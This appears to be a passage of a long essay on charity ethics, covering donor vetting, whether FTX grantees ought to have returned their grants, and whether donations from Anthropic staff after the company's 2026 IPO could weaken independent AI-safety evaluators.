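A rough calculation supports a higher threshold. If the report and the meetings take 50 hours at $100 an hour, they cost half of a $10,000 gift but only 0.5% of a $1 million one. The benefit also grows with the size of the gift. Suppose that one in 200 donors of $1 million is a fraudster, that a check catches one fraudster in ten, and that each catch prevents a scandal that would cost good causes $20 million. Each check is then worth $10,000 on average, twice what it costs. If a scandal over a $10,000 donor would cost only $100,000, a check at the same rates is worth $50, or half an hour of someone's time.

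If checks catch only one fraudster in 1,000, even the check on a million-dollar donor is worth just $100, and Yudkowsky is right. But how much a check would find depends on the kind of donor. A search of public records would probably have missed FTX's fraud, but it would have found Epstein's conviction in a few minutes. This favours a quick search for every fairly large donor and a much more thorough inquiry for the few who give millions. Jason, who had asked about returning the money in 2022, similarly said of FTX that gifts of tens of millions a year need a process designed for that donor.

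A shared vetting service would be cheaper still. If 20 charities each spend $2,000 checking the same donor, they spend $40,000 on work that one of them could have done and shared. Impact Ops, which provides operational support to effective altruist organisations, already offers vetting. But if every charity relied on the same service, one mistake would mislead them all. They could all reject a donor because of a false report, or accept a fraudster who had passed once, much as Sequoia's approval reassured people about FTX. The service could reduce this risk by publishing what it checked, so that a charity doesn't mistake "no convictions found" for "honest". It also shouldn't take money from the donors it vets.

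### What regulators and fundraisers advise

According to the Directory of Social Change's *Even if, technically, we can take money*, the Charity Commission typically expects trustees of British charities to accept or keep a donation unless they have good cause not to. The Commission also tells trustees to make sure they are "sufficiently informed" before deciding. Together these rules seem sensible, since trustees can't know whether they have good cause to refuse a donation until they have looked into the donor.

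The Directory's article compares a tainted donation to a wrapped muffin abandoned on a train. A starving charity may have to eat it, while one that is only "a bit peckish" can decline. Need can justify accepting a known risk, but it doesn't excuse a charity from finding out what the risk is. A desperate charity should probably check more carefully, because it has the strongest motive to believe that the donation is fine.

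American fundraisers mostly rely on voluntary codes. The Johnson Center, which studies philanthropy, points to the ethics codes of the Association of Fundraising Professionals and Independent Sector. It also lists questions for a charity to settle, such as whom to consult, how to announce a decision and what it can do besides refusing or returning a gift. In the radio report *Philanthropy in science has little oversight. Jeffrey Epstein exploited that*, a representative of the association said that universities vet donors' reputations extensively. Jeffrey Flier, a former dean of Harvard Medical School, said that big universities often save their scrutiny for the biggest donors. Epstein's ten gifts to MIT averaged $85,000, so a university that looks closely only at its biggest donors could easily miss someone like him. Adding up each donor's gifts over the year, as Creative Commons does, makes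 it harder for a donor to stay below the threshold for scrutiny.

The release of the Epstein files in 2026 revived the subject. Vox's *How charities should handle the next Jeffrey Epstein* (2026) reports that most charities still have no plan for such donors, and that the Gates Foundation has authorised an external review that will assess its vetting policies. Art Taylor, the president of the fundraisers' association, told Vox that many organisations say they know their donors, and asked, "But do we really?" That question applies more to FTX than to Epstein. Harvard barred Epstein's donations after he pleaded guilty in 2008, and the people at MIT who hid his name knew who he was. Better research wouldn't have helped MIT, because it lacked a rule that somebody would enforce.

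Vox also concludes that money from a sleazy source is rarely worth it in the long run. That may be true, but the evidence is one-sided because charities that took such money and got away with it don't appear in the news, and nobody knows how many there are.

Finding out about a donor's misconduct late can be expensive, even for a charity that wants to do the right thing. In *Epstein Files Highlight Reputational and Legal Risks of Problematic Benefactors*, the law firm Foley & Lardner warns that a charity that returns a large gift or takes a donor's name off a building may face a lawsuit over the naming rights or, in extreme cases, a defamation claim. Other donors may also worry about their own agreements. A morals clause, which lets the charity remove the name if the donor is disgraced, reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it. The charity can most easily ask for one before the money arrives,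 when the donor still wants something from it.

The Directory of Social Change advises charities to keep a record of what they decided and why. If the food bank's director writes down in April that she looked up the bookkeeper, found nothing and asked where the $10,000 came from, she will have good evidence in May that her ignorance was innocent. Keeping a record also makes wilful blindness harder, because she would have to write down that she heard a rumour and chose not to ask.

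## Whether money found to be stolen must be returned

Suppose the food bank's director checked the bookkeeper in April, found nothing and made a note of it. In May the police tell her that he stole the $10,000 he donated. If the money is still in the food bank's account, she should send it to his employer, and few people would give her much credit for it. If she has already spent it on food, it is far less obvious that she has to find another $10,000. When FTX failed, the people and organisations that had received its grants had spent all, some or none of the money.

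### An outsider's demand

In a post on the movement's forum, *If you received FTX grant money you should return it*, someone who was not an effective altruist and had never owned cryptocurrency argued that the grants were the proceeds of a crime with real victims. The writer said that every grantee should therefore pay all of the money to FTX's bankruptcy estate, which would pass it on to customers and other creditors, and that keeping it meant "ratifying the criminal fraud".

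Much of the post is about grantees' motives. The author complained that they kept asking whether anyone could legally force them to pay, and plainly hoped the answer was no. People who had declined to judge whether FTX committed fraud, saying they weren't lawyers, spoke confidently about bankruptcy deadlines when their own grants were at stake. One grantee suggested that he had given FTX fair value by improving its reputation. This makes his moral position worse, because it amounts to saying that he sold respectability to a fraudster.

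Forum members pointed out that several of their most popular posts had expressed sympathy for the depositors, and the author conceded that he or she had overstated the point. Some members agreed that grantees were reasoning in their own interest. A selfish motive is a good reason to check an argument closely, but the argument may still be right.

The author also warned of prison, citing the Model Penal Code (a template for American criminal law), under which someone who keeps property knowing it is stolen commits theft. That threat was stronger for someone keeping a stolen car than for someone keeping dollars from a company that also had some honest revenue. In the cases described below, the recipients dealt with FTX's bankruptcy lawyers, who wanted money.

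### A wallet and a scholarship

The author defended the demand with a story. A stranger runs towards you, and you beg him for cash. Without stopping, he throws you a wallet. Seconds later a crowd arrives, including the man he robbed. You didn't know the wallet was stolen, but you know now, and your earlier ignorance is no reason to keep it.

A commenter replied that people don't apply for wallets, and thought a better comparison was a student who wins a scholarship and learns two weeks into college that the Libyan dictator Muammar Gaddafi paid for it. The law doesn't require the student to repay the money, but a third party is collecting it from anyone who wants to repay. The student can't afford college without the scholarship, and the collector might keep 75% of the money rather than pass it to the people Gaddafi harmed. The commenter thought that returning the money in that situation seemed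 admirable but hardly obligatory.

The wallet is intact, its owner is in front of you, and returning it leaves you no worse off than you were a minute ago. The student, by contrast, has made plans that depend on the money, and its owners may be impossible to find. Most people's intuitions change if these details do. If the student still had all $20,000 in the bank, and Gaddafi had stolen it from a family who were now asking for it, the student should probably give it back, even if that meant leaving college. If you had already spent the cash in the wallet on a taxi to take an injured stranger to hospital, you would owe the owner the wallet and an explanation, but you probably wouldn't have to repay the fare.

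So neither story settles what grantees in general should do, because an unspent grant is more like the wallet, and a grant that someone has lived on for six months is more like the scholarship.

### Yudkowsky's electricity company

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who couldn't recall receiving any money directly from the Future Fund, argued on the same forum that grantees were not obliged to pay the money back, especially if they had done the work or if repaying would cause them hardship. He compared them to FTX's electricity company and to a plumber who worked on its building. FTX may have paid the electricity company with customers' money, but nobody expects a refund, because the company delivered the electricity. The plumber shouldn't agonise over the fee either. He argued that a grantee who did useful research also sold something for a price and is entitled to keep the payment.

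People who work for charities usually charge less than their work is worth. Yudkowsky thought this generosity did not weaken their claim to what they did charge, or entitle anyone to demand more generosity from them. He suspected that critics pursued charities because conscientious people are easy targets. FTX had bought the naming rights to a Miami sports arena in a $135 million deal, and he expected Miami to laugh at anyone who asked for all the money back.

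He did think that grantees who could no longer do the work should perhaps return part of the money, once it was clear that it would reach FTX's customers. But they should keep enough to cover a month of looking for another job. He did not think each grantee had to worry about whether repaying would make effective altruism look better.

He also worried, though with much less confidence, that in some people the habit of giving up everything for others is close to the habit of giving up the rules that stop them from hurting others. He wanted more effective altruists to do a job, get paid and regard the money as their own.

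The comparison with the electricity company is more convincing from the grantee's side than from the depositors'. FTX got about $1,000 worth of electricity when it spent $1,000 on it, so in principle its customers were no worse off, but a $1,000 grant for a study of pandemics gave it nothing it could use to repay anybody. Bankruptcy law makes a similar distinction, and generally protects people who in good faith gave the bankrupt company something of roughly equal value. The outsider made this point too, arguing that a donor who pays for a university's stadium has made a gift, even though the university must use the money to build it.

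But a researcher who worked for six months in good faith can't get those months back, whoever benefited from the research. Another commenter imagined a thief who pays a mechanic $3,000 in stolen cash for repairs, then crashes the car and dies penniless. Either the honest mechanic or the robbery victim has to lose $3,000. The commenter would let the mechanic keep the money, and would choose this rule even without knowing which of the two they would be, because a society works badly if people can't count on keeping fair wages for their work.

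This seems right for finished work, but it does not cover money that a grantee has yet to earn. Yudkowsky went too far if he meant that grantees who were still able to do the work could carry on as before. If an electricity company was paid for a year in advance and then learned that the customer had stolen the money, it could stop supplying power and refund the unused months.

### Discouraging the next fraudster

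Yudkowsky accepted one argument for returning the money, that doing so denies wrongdoers what they wanted. FTX's leaders had said they were getting rich to do good. If the good causes keep the money, the next person tempted to steal for a good cause can expect the plan to work, at least in part.

He called this a valid consideration, although he doubted that Bankman-Fried had acted for the sake of good causes. He guessed that Alameda had made a big mistake in mid-2022 and that pride had then led to a cover-up. He also thought that a grantee with little money could leave repayment to someone else. Perhaps the next effective altruist billionaire could pay FTX's victims the amount the Future Fund had spent, plus interest.

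Besides sparing poor grantees, the suggestion would serve the aim of cancelling the good that the thief bought. For that aim, it doesn't matter who pays, as long as the cause ends up with that much less money. A billionaire who pays $140 million to the victims instead of to pandemic research undoes the Future Fund's contribution about as well as the grantees could. The argument from ownership, however, applies to whoever holds the depositors' money, so it gives little reason to repay money that a researcher spent on rent in July.

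The deterrence argument covers every dollar of the grants, spent or unspent, so it calls for returning more money than the ownership argument does. It is also more speculative, because returning the money would deter only would-be fraudsters who know what happened to FTX's grants and care about it. The argument gives the movement as a whole a reason to repay, but it is too weak to justify financially ruining a researcher who earns $60,000 a year.

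### Which grantees owe what

The outsider first demanded that all of the money be returned, but conceded in the comments that asking grantees to return what they had already spent would be too much. After that, the disagreement was mainly about particular cases.

For example, a researcher might receive $60,000 in May 2022 for a year of work, at $5,000 a month. The last column in the table is a judgement about what the researcher should return, based on the arguments so far.

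| What the researcher did | Money left | Amount to return |
|---|---|---|
| Kept an old job and had not started when FTX failed | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Left a job and had worked for six months when FTX failed | $30,000 | $25,000, keeping one month's costs |
| Had finished early and spent everything when FTX failed | $0 | $0 |
| Had worked for six months when FTX failed, then spent the rest on a holiday | $0 | $25,000 |

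The researcher who went on holiday owes the money because otherwise anyone could escape the duty to return stolen money by spending it quickly. The duty depends on what people had spent, or had irrevocably promised to others, before they had good reason to think the money was stolen. A charity that had by then paid a non-refundable deposit for a conference is in the same position as one that had already held the conference.

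Giving stolen money away doesn't change who owns it. If a thief gives a stolen car to a grandmother and she gives it to her grandson, it still belongs to the original owner. But the researcher's landlord can keep the rent, because the landlord provided a place to live in return and had no reason to suspect anything. Some people asked whether landlords and grocers would have to refund FTX money too, and by this reasoning they would not.

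Hardship is the strongest reason not to repay when the money has already been spent. A penniless person who catches the stolen wallet still has to give it back, because being poor doesn't make the money theirs, and the owner may be poor too. But once the cash is spent, the owner can only ask the finder to repay it with their own money, and needing that money for rent is a good reason to refuse. The commenter who proposed the scholarship comparison described an organisation with ten researchers that had spent millions of FTX's dollars. If it went bankrupt trying to repay, ten innocent people would lose their jobs to compensate other innocent people. The outsider insisted that grantees were not victims, which is too harsh on someone who left a secure job for a grant that vanished. Still, losing the chance to work on a favourite cause is a much smaller harm than losing one's savings.

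The idea that grants made before the fraud are clean is harder to apply. If FTX was honest until June 2022, a grant paid that March came from honest earnings. One commenter thought FTX had probably become fraudulent around the middle of that year, after the cryptocurrency Luna crashed in May. Another replied that, given how badly FTX was run, nobody should assume it had ever been honest.

In the appeals court's decision in *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried*, Judge Parker (2026) agreed with the trial judge that FTX's customers "were defrauded as soon as" Bankman-Fried transferred their money to Alameda. So the date that matters is when he first moved customers' deposits, which could be well before FTX was short of cash. His co-founder Gary Wang testified that Alameda's special privileges included a $65 billion line of credit, and that some money customers thought they had deposited with FTX went into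 Alameda's bank account. That sounds more like a standing arrangement than an emergency measure in the summer of 2022. A grantee with money left over should be slow to assume that the fraud began late, because a late date would benefit them.

### Two cents in the dollar

Another commenter asked whether repayment was worth the trouble, since full repayment by every grantee would still leave about 98% of the customers' $8 billion loss and put hundreds of grantees in financial trouble. A later post by a grantee, *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite*, puts FTX's philanthropic giving at $190 million instead of $140 million, which would raise the grants' share of the loss from 1.75% to about 2.4%.

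The outsider called this argument "unworthy", which is fair but doesn't explain what is wrong with it. The $8 billion is about 57 sums of $140 million. If a sum that small is not worth returning, the holders of the other 56 can make the same argument, and the customers get nothing. In practice, a bankruptcy estate recovers money from many sources, most of them small compared with the total. A customer who lost $10,000 would also be glad to get back $175, their share of the $140 million, and has as good a claim to it as to the rest.

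The size of the sum matters when collecting it costs more than it brings in. FTX's lawyers told the bankruptcy court that suing many of the smaller grantees would not have been economical. This is a good reason for the estate not to sue someone for $3,000, but it doesn't justify that person keeping the money if they can simply send it back.

Effective altruists may be more tempted to argue that the money does more good where it is. Sending $1.25 million to cryptocurrency traders instead of buying bednets means that about 227 more children will die. One commenter replied that if FTX had given the money to opera companies, most people would tell them to return whatever they hadn't used. Anyone who gives a different answer for AI safety or malaria is claiming a right to make crime victims "involuntary donors" to those causes. The outsider imagined a man who unknowingly accepts a stolen car and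 uses it to make deliveries for a food bank. He has to return the car when the owner turns up, however useful the deliveries are.

The depositors are free to give their money to malaria charities once they have it back. If effective altruists had the right to make that choice for them, they would also have had it before the theft, and then it is hard to see what Bankman-Fried did wrong.

The comparison with opera also supports letting grantees keep their pay. If nobody would ask a soprano to repay her fee for last spring's performances, a malaria researcher shouldn't have to repay last spring's salary just because effective altruists profess higher ideals. The commenter and Yudkowsky agree on this point.

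### What recipients did

In November 2022, grantees who wanted to repay had no obvious way to do so. The estate was only just forming, and anyone who sent the money to the wrong place might have to pay again. Their best option was to stop spending the money and wait.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), Paul Christiano's organisation, promised in *Funding from FTX* (2022) to set its $1.25 million grant aside until it was clear how to return the money responsibly. ARC said the decision was unusually easy because most of the money was unspent and other supporters were happy to fill the gap. It added that it might reconsider if FTX's customers and creditors were unexpectedly repaid in full.

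By far the largest repayment described here came from Effective Ventures' British and American charities. *FTX Strikes Deal To Recoup $22.5M In Charitable Donations* (Cameron, 2023) reports that in November 2023 FTX asked a Delaware bankruptcy judge to approve a settlement under which the American charity would hand over more than $22.5 million. Effective Ventures' *EV updates*, published that December, gives the total for both charities as $26,786,503, equal to everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The Charity Commission later wrote that the British charity had returned $4,246,503.16. Adding the American charity's share of $22.54 million gives the same total, though habryka, in *habryka's quick takes*, found the Commission's figure hard to reconcile with it.

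The phrase "100% of the funds" is accurate only for funds received in 2022. The American charity had also received about $2.7 million in 2018 and 2019, and the estate agreed not to pursue that money. Some of those payments were more than four years old when FTX went bankrupt, so the estate would have had trouble recovering them in court.

Effective Ventures said that the money for the settlement came either from FTX originally or from donors who knew about the settlement and supported using their gifts for it. People who gave to its projects for other reasons were therefore not unknowingly paying FTX's creditors. It is less clear whether Effective Ventures repaid the money out of conscience. Commenters on the forum thought it probably had no good legal defence for the 2022 money, and an organisation that settles a claim it expects to lose deserves only modest credit for honesty.

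BERI, a nonprofit that supports university research on existential risks, also returned all its FTX funds, after settlement proceedings. In November 2023, the news organisation ProPublica voluntarily agreed to return a grant from the Bankman-Fried family's foundation. It had promised to do so the year before but waited until it was clear who should receive the money. According to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Reaches Settlements With Silicon Valley Charity, Evolve Bank* (2024), two settlements brought the estate about $21 million. Evolve Bank held $12.77 million of that in FTX's accounts, which leaves roughly $8 million from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. ABI (2023), summarising a Reuters report, says that some university researchers were trying to repay their Future Fund grants before anyone could order them to.

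These cases are probably not typical, because organisations have reason to announce that they repaid money but not that they kept it. But they refute the outsider's suggestion that effective altruists would express sympathy and keep everything.

### Whether customers have got their money back

FTX's customers have recovered far more than expected in 2022. Unchained's *FTX to Send Roughly $900 Million to Creditors in Fifth Distribution* reports that the payments scheduled for 31 July 2026 would bring both American and international customers to 105% of their approved claims. Ordinary unsecured creditors and those with loan claims would reach 103%, and people with the smallest claims 120%. White (2026), in *Second Circuit rejects Sam Bankman-Fried’s appeal*, notes that FTX's early investment in the AI company Anthropic contributed a lot to these recoveries.

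The percentages make repayment look more complete than it is, because the bankruptcy court valued every claim in dollars at the prices of 11 November 2022, when bitcoin was near $16,000. A customer who had one bitcoin on FTX is due about $16,800. If the price had since quadrupled, the coin would be worth $64,000. Many customers also sold their claims years ago to funds that buy distressed debt, so the funds collect the 105%. If a customer who needed cash sold a $10,000 claim for $3,000, the fund gets $10,500 and the customer is still $7,000 short. EconoTimes' *Bankman-Fried’s $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts* (2026) adds that some claims are still in dispute and that customers must pass verification to be paid, so the rates don't prove that every customer has received the money.

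None of this makes the fraud less wrong. DW's *Sam Bankman-Fried sentenced to 25 years over FTX fraud* reports that at the 2024 sentencing, Judge Kaplan called it speculative and misleading to claim that customers would be paid in full. He said that a thief who bets his loot in Las Vegas and wins isn't entitled to a shorter sentence for repaying his victims out of the winnings. That claim has since largely come true in dollar terms, but Kaplan's analogy still holds. The appeals court likewise held that later gains on the investments don't matter to a charge of fraud.

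For grantees, however, the repayments change who would receive returned money. If the stolen wallet contained $100 and the robber has since won at roulette and paid his victim $105, the cash in your hand is no longer keeping the victim from his money. Similarly, very little of $1,000 sent to the estate today would reach someone who lost their savings. Most of it would go to creditors who have already received more than 100% of their claims, to funds that bought claims cheaply, or perhaps to FTX's preferred shareholders, who are due $95 million in all.

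So the case for returning a grant was much stronger in 2022 than it is now. The people who returned money early didn't necessarily make a mistake, since they couldn't have known that an investment in Anthropic would pay off so well. ARC had allowed for the possibility that FTX's customers would be made whole, and could now argue that this has happened. A customer who had held bitcoin would dispute that.

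In *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite*, a grantee describes having $6,000 left from $33,000 in FTX money. The legal duty to return it expired in 2024, but the author still judged keeping it indefensible. That seems right if keeping it means using it for oneself, since the author hadn't earned the $6,000 and never would. It is less clear where the money should go. Customers who sold their claims at a loss have the best moral case, but they are hard to find. If they can't be found, then under Aquinas's rule, it would go to good works. People concerned with deterrence would object that the fraud was meant to fund good causes, but $6,000 is too little to tempt a future fraudster.

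### The charities of the Presidents Club

In 2022, effective altruists looking for a precedent found one in the Presidents Club's men-only fundraising dinner. Two undercover Financial Times journalists reported in January 2018 that guests had groped many of the hostesses. The Guardian then asked the charities that had received money what they would do with it.

| Response | Charities | Money received |
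|---|---|---|
| Would send the money back | 4 | £1,205,000 |
| Would refuse future gifts | 5 | £65,640 |
| No comment | 10 | £222,234 |

Fifteen of the 19 charities appear to have kept the money, although some recorded as "no comment" may just not have answered in time. But the four that promised to return their gifts held about 81% of the money. The two biggest recipients were children's hospitals. Great Ormond Street received £530,000 and had reserves about 75 times as large, while Evelina received £650,000 and had reserves about 44 times as large. The promises may overstate how much was returned, since some hospitals later changed their minds. Several charities said they couldn't return money they had already spent.

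The precedent is a poor guide for FTX grantees, because the guests at the dinner had given their own money. The hostesses had a strong complaint against the men, and perhaps a claim to compensation, but the donated money had never been theirs. Returning the gifts let a charity distance itself from the dinner but did nothing obvious for the women. An FTX grantee had a much better reason to return the money, because it could go to the people who had lost it.

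FTX grantees also tended to find repayment harder than Great Ormond Street did. A hospital with £39.5 million in reserves can easily return £530,000, while a researcher who has been living on a grant may have no other money. None of the 19 charities is known to have offered to return part of its gift, perhaps because they thought a partial return would look evasive. But a researcher who returned the unspent $25,000 and kept the pay for six months of finished work would have had no reason to be embarrassed.

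## Whether money from a contested business weakens independent judgement

Suppose a small institute tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, and employees of an AI company provide 60% of its budget. The employees sincerely want honest tests. They also earned the money lawfully, so the main reason for returning an FTX grant, that the money was stolen from depositors, doesn't apply. The institute then finds a serious fault in the company's newest model. Its director knows that a harsh report could cost the institute most of next year's income, and anyone who reads a mild one may wonder what she would have written if someone else had paid.

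### Bribery, conflicts of interest, selection and drift

If the company offers the director $500,000 to delete a paragraph and she agrees, she has taken a bribe, and both sides know what the money was for. None of the critics discussed below accuses donors from the AI company Anthropic of bribery.

The director's situation gives her a conflict of interest because she would gain from one finding and lose from another. She would still have that conflict if she published the whole truth, so pointing it out doesn't accuse her of dishonesty.

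Donors can also change what the public hears without changing any researcher's views. In a hypothetical field of ten institutes with five researchers each, half of the institutes want the law to limit AI companies and half prefer voluntary measures. Company employees donate to the institutes they agree with, as most donors do, and the five that prefer voluntary measures each grow to 15 researchers. Nobody has changed their mind, but the share of researchers who favour legal limits has fallen from 50% to 25%. A legislator who counts experts would mistake this for a shift in expert opinion.

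A community's sense of what is normal can also drift. If your friends take jobs at an AI company one after another and remain the thoughtful people you knew, you may stop asking whether the company should exist. Your change of mind would be sincere, and too gradual for you to say when it happened.

### What Anthropic and its staff have promised

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The price of $83 a share valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the company raised a record $81.3 billion.

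The charitable promises come in three parts. Each of the seven co-founders has pledged to give away 80% of their shares. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5% of the company's shares to a new Public Benefit Fund. Many employees have also pledged shares, which the company matches. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that about half its staff take part in the matching and that the three parts together come to roughly 20% of its shares. The last row of the table is that 20% minus the other two parts.

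| Promise | Share of the company | Value at $83 a share | What is uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-founders' pledges | about 7.5% | $112 billion | Voluntary and revocable |
| Public Benefit Fund | 5% | $75 billion | Subject to stockholders' approval |
| Staff pledges and match | perhaps 7.5% | perhaps $113 billion | Many staff can't give most of their shares until spring |

The $112 billion and the spring date come from Pollard (2026) in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The company's filing for investors describes the founders' pledges as voluntary and revocable, as reported by Sataua (2026) in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*.

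If the founders gave their shares away, they would lose money but little control. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), a company owned by the founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to shareholders. Sataua calculates that a founder could donate 98% of their shares and still help decide how those votes are cast. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a counterweight, since its "financially disinterested" trustees can elect a majority of the board.

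The fund will also give charities that expect its grants a reason to want Anthropic to grow quickly, which some AI safety groups think it should not do. For every 50% rise in Anthropic's value above a set baseline, the board may add another 2% of the company's shares to the fund. If the baseline is $1.5 trillion and the company grows to $2.25 trillion, the fund could more than double, from $75 billion to $157.5 billion.

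### Ties to effective altruism and a complaint about candour

Effective altruists expect much of this money to go to their causes, because many people at Anthropic share their ideas. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* (2026) describes some of the main ties. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Her brother Dario, the chief executive, has signed the Giving What We Can pledge to donate at least a tenth of his income. In February 2026 nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco, more than twice as many as from four rival AI companies combined.

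The ties extend to Anthropic's governance. In 2025 Zachary Robinson, the chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism, was a member of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and two other trustees had worked for GiveWell or run a charity that GiveWell funded. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, had joined the trust. A trustee who owns no shares in Anthropic has no financial interest in the ordinary sense, but may still run an organisation that hopes for donations from people who own many.

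In 2025 Wired asked about Anthropic's ties to effective altruism. Daniela Amodei answered that she was "not the expert on effective altruism", didn't identify with the term and thought it "a bit of an outdated term". Amanda Askell, an early employee, said she had met effective altruists at the company but that the movement was "not a theme of the organization or anything". A member of the movement's forum then complained that it was dishonest to suggest the ties weren't strong, and said this made it harder to trust Anthropic to be honest when more was at stake.

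Defenders replied that people can stop identifying with a movement, that some of the pledges the complaint cited were over ten years old, and that the article itself described several of the links. An Anthropic employee who identifies as an effective altruist thought the quotes were fairly misleading in isolation, since the company owed far more to the movement than almost any other large company did. But he also thought it is very hard to look good when a journalist searches your public statements for the most damaging ones.

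The complaint has some force by the standard applied to the food bank's director, who misled a reporter with a true sentence about local families. Someone who read only those two quotes wouldn't guess that the president's husband had founded two of the movement's best-known organisations. But the quotes are only a few dozen words, given in answer to questions that Wired didn't print, so they are weak evidence of a company policy. The company does have a motive to keep its distance from the movement, which the Trump White House has sharply criticised, according to *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026). The complaint matters here because readers can't take a connection into account if they don't know about it.

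### Lawful money from conscientious people

Peter Singer told Pollard that the new wealth was "a once-in-a-lifetime kind of opportunity" to reduce extreme poverty. Spending 1% of the founders' pledges on bednets, at $5,500 a life, would save about 200,000 children, if enough places still needed nets. Jeff Kaufman, who thought effective altruists had trusted FTX too much, pointed out to Transformer that nobody would claw these donations back even if the AI industry collapsed, because the donors had earned their shares legitimately.

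Leif Wenar is a harsher critic of the movement, but he expects most of Anthropic's staff to keep their promises. He told the same outlet that they seemed "very smart and morally motivated", and that he would be "very enthusiastic" if they spent the money improving their own industry, which they know better than anyone. He also warned that paying people to hold you accountable is risky, and that companies will find it hard to resist competitive pressure unless the whole industry is accountable.

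This case is very strong for bednets. A malaria charity that depends on donations from Anthropic's staff has a conflict of interest about AI, but nobody consults it about AI, and its nets work equally well whoever pays for them. Its main worry should be a fall in Anthropic's share price. But people rely on the judgement of an institute that advises governments on how to regulate Anthropic, and a donor can weaken that judgement without meaning to.

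In late 2025, a commenter on *The funding conversation we left unfinished* doubted that the movement needed to prepare for this. The commenter gave Anthropic perhaps a 50% chance of going public within two years, and expected rich donors to mostly manage their own giving, as Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna had done. Anthropic went public within one year. It is still unknown whether the money will flow through the movement's own funds, but donors can affect institutes that hope for their support without using those funds.

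### Rowe's fear of easy choices

About six months before FTX collapsed, Abraham Rowe drafted but never published a post warning that the movement was one bad news story away from ruining its reputation. He began to have the same feelings again around March 2026, and in May he published a post about them, *Reflections on Anthropic and EA* (Rowe, 2026).

He said that Anthropic is "very different from FTX". It is a legitimate company, he didn't think anyone there was committing an enormous fraud, and many of the staff he had met were thoughtful and generous. He worried about what the prospect of their money was doing to everyone else. He was leaving his job to start a narrowly focused charity, which he and others had calculated was the most good he could do. Yet people kept hinting that he was making a mistake by turning down better-paid jobs and not moving to San Francisco, where someone had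 told him he could have 10 to 1,000 times as much influence over the future. He also knew people who now spent more time trying to influence Anthropic's staff than working out how to do good.

Rowe imagined the tempting jobs without the extra pay or the closeness to power, and found that "they lose all appeal". Anyone can use this test. If a researcher would turn down a tempting job if it paid her current salary and was in a dull town, she probably isn't attracted by the good it would do.

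A commenter called Mjreard replied that other people may simply disagree with Rowe about what does the most good, and that arguing about particular projects is better than arguing about general vibes. Ben West couldn't think of many convincing examples of people corrupted by money. He said the people he knew who had moved from safety research to building more powerful models had been inclined that way from the start. But calebp, another commenter, answered that clever people who had been corrupted would "present as thoughtful people with reasons that are hard to dismiss quickly", so West was asking for evidence that would rarely turn up.

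Rowe and West both have a point. If corruption looks like an honest change of mind, Rowe can't show that it is happening, but West's failure to notice any isn't very reassuring either. Rowe's evidence is mostly a feeling, and he admitted he didn't know how well calibrated it was. It is still some evidence, because he had the same feeling in early 2022, when few people wanted to hear it.

A commenter on *The funding conversation we left unfinished* gave a more specific example. He had talked to Bankman-Fried, and even after the crash he was reluctant to insult him in case Bankman-Fried regained his influence. If a ruined man's money could have this effect, the prospect of $300 billion not yet granted could easily have a larger one, because people hoping for a grant have more need to stay agreeable than grantees who already have the money.

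### Colbourn's comparison with FTX

Greg Colbourn thought Rowe was worrying about the wrong thing. In two comments on Rowe's post, he called Anthropic "far far worse than FTX" because he believes it is putting everyone on Earth at risk of extinction. He urged its staff to resign publicly and sell their shares, since their donations would be of little use "if we're all dead in short order". Because of this issue, he no longer considers himself an effective altruist.

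Arithmetic can support the comparison between FTX and Anthropic, though it sounds extreme. FTX's victims lost about $11 billion. If a company adds a one in 10,000 chance that everyone alive will die, the expected toll is about 800,000 deaths. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warns investors of such a risk in its filing. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the company still plays the danger down "quite a lot" there.

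The same arithmetic can also favour Anthropic. The company says that if only careful companies hold back, less careful ones will take the lead. If having Anthropic in the lead lowers the chance of disaster by one in 10,000, it saves 800,000 lives in expectation. Colbourn's comments don't address that possibility. FTX also deceived its customers about a crime, while Anthropic's business is legal and its main danger is described in a public document. That makes Anthropic's conduct more honest than FTX's, but it doesn't make the product safer.

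Even if Colbourn is right, it doesn't follow that a malaria charity should refuse the shares. Refusing them would not slow the company down, though accepting them might help it a little, because employees with doubts about their work can tell themselves that it pays for bednets. One commenter on *The funding conversation we left unfinished* understood that Anthropic had introduced donation matching partly to recruit altruistic people. A charity could reduce this effect by saying publicly that a gift is no reason to stay in a job the donor thinks is wrong.

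Most people can't check for themselves whether Colbourn is right. They have to rely on specialists who test AI models and study how the industry behaves. If many of those specialists are paid from donations by Anthropic's staff, the public will have trouble knowing how far to trust a reassuring answer.

### Dependence without bad motives

Another effective altruist developed this worry in a forum post in early 2026, comparing the situation to a drug company funding the institute that evaluates its drugs. Even if the drugs are good and the researchers honest, the institute becomes less able to say that a drug doesn't work, and the public needs it to have that ability before a bad drug comes along. The author called this regulatory capture, and also used the blogger Scott Alexander's term "Moloch", which refers to traps in which people each act sensibly but together produce a result that none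 of them chose.

The argument doesn't require any donor to be selfish, so praising the donors' characters, as Wenar does, can't answer it. Daniela Amodei has said that Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation, which must balance profit against a stated public purpose, helps outsiders "hold us accountable" (Gamboa, 2026, in *Anthropic expands AI support for nonprofits*). That only works if some of those outsiders don't depend on the company's goodwill.

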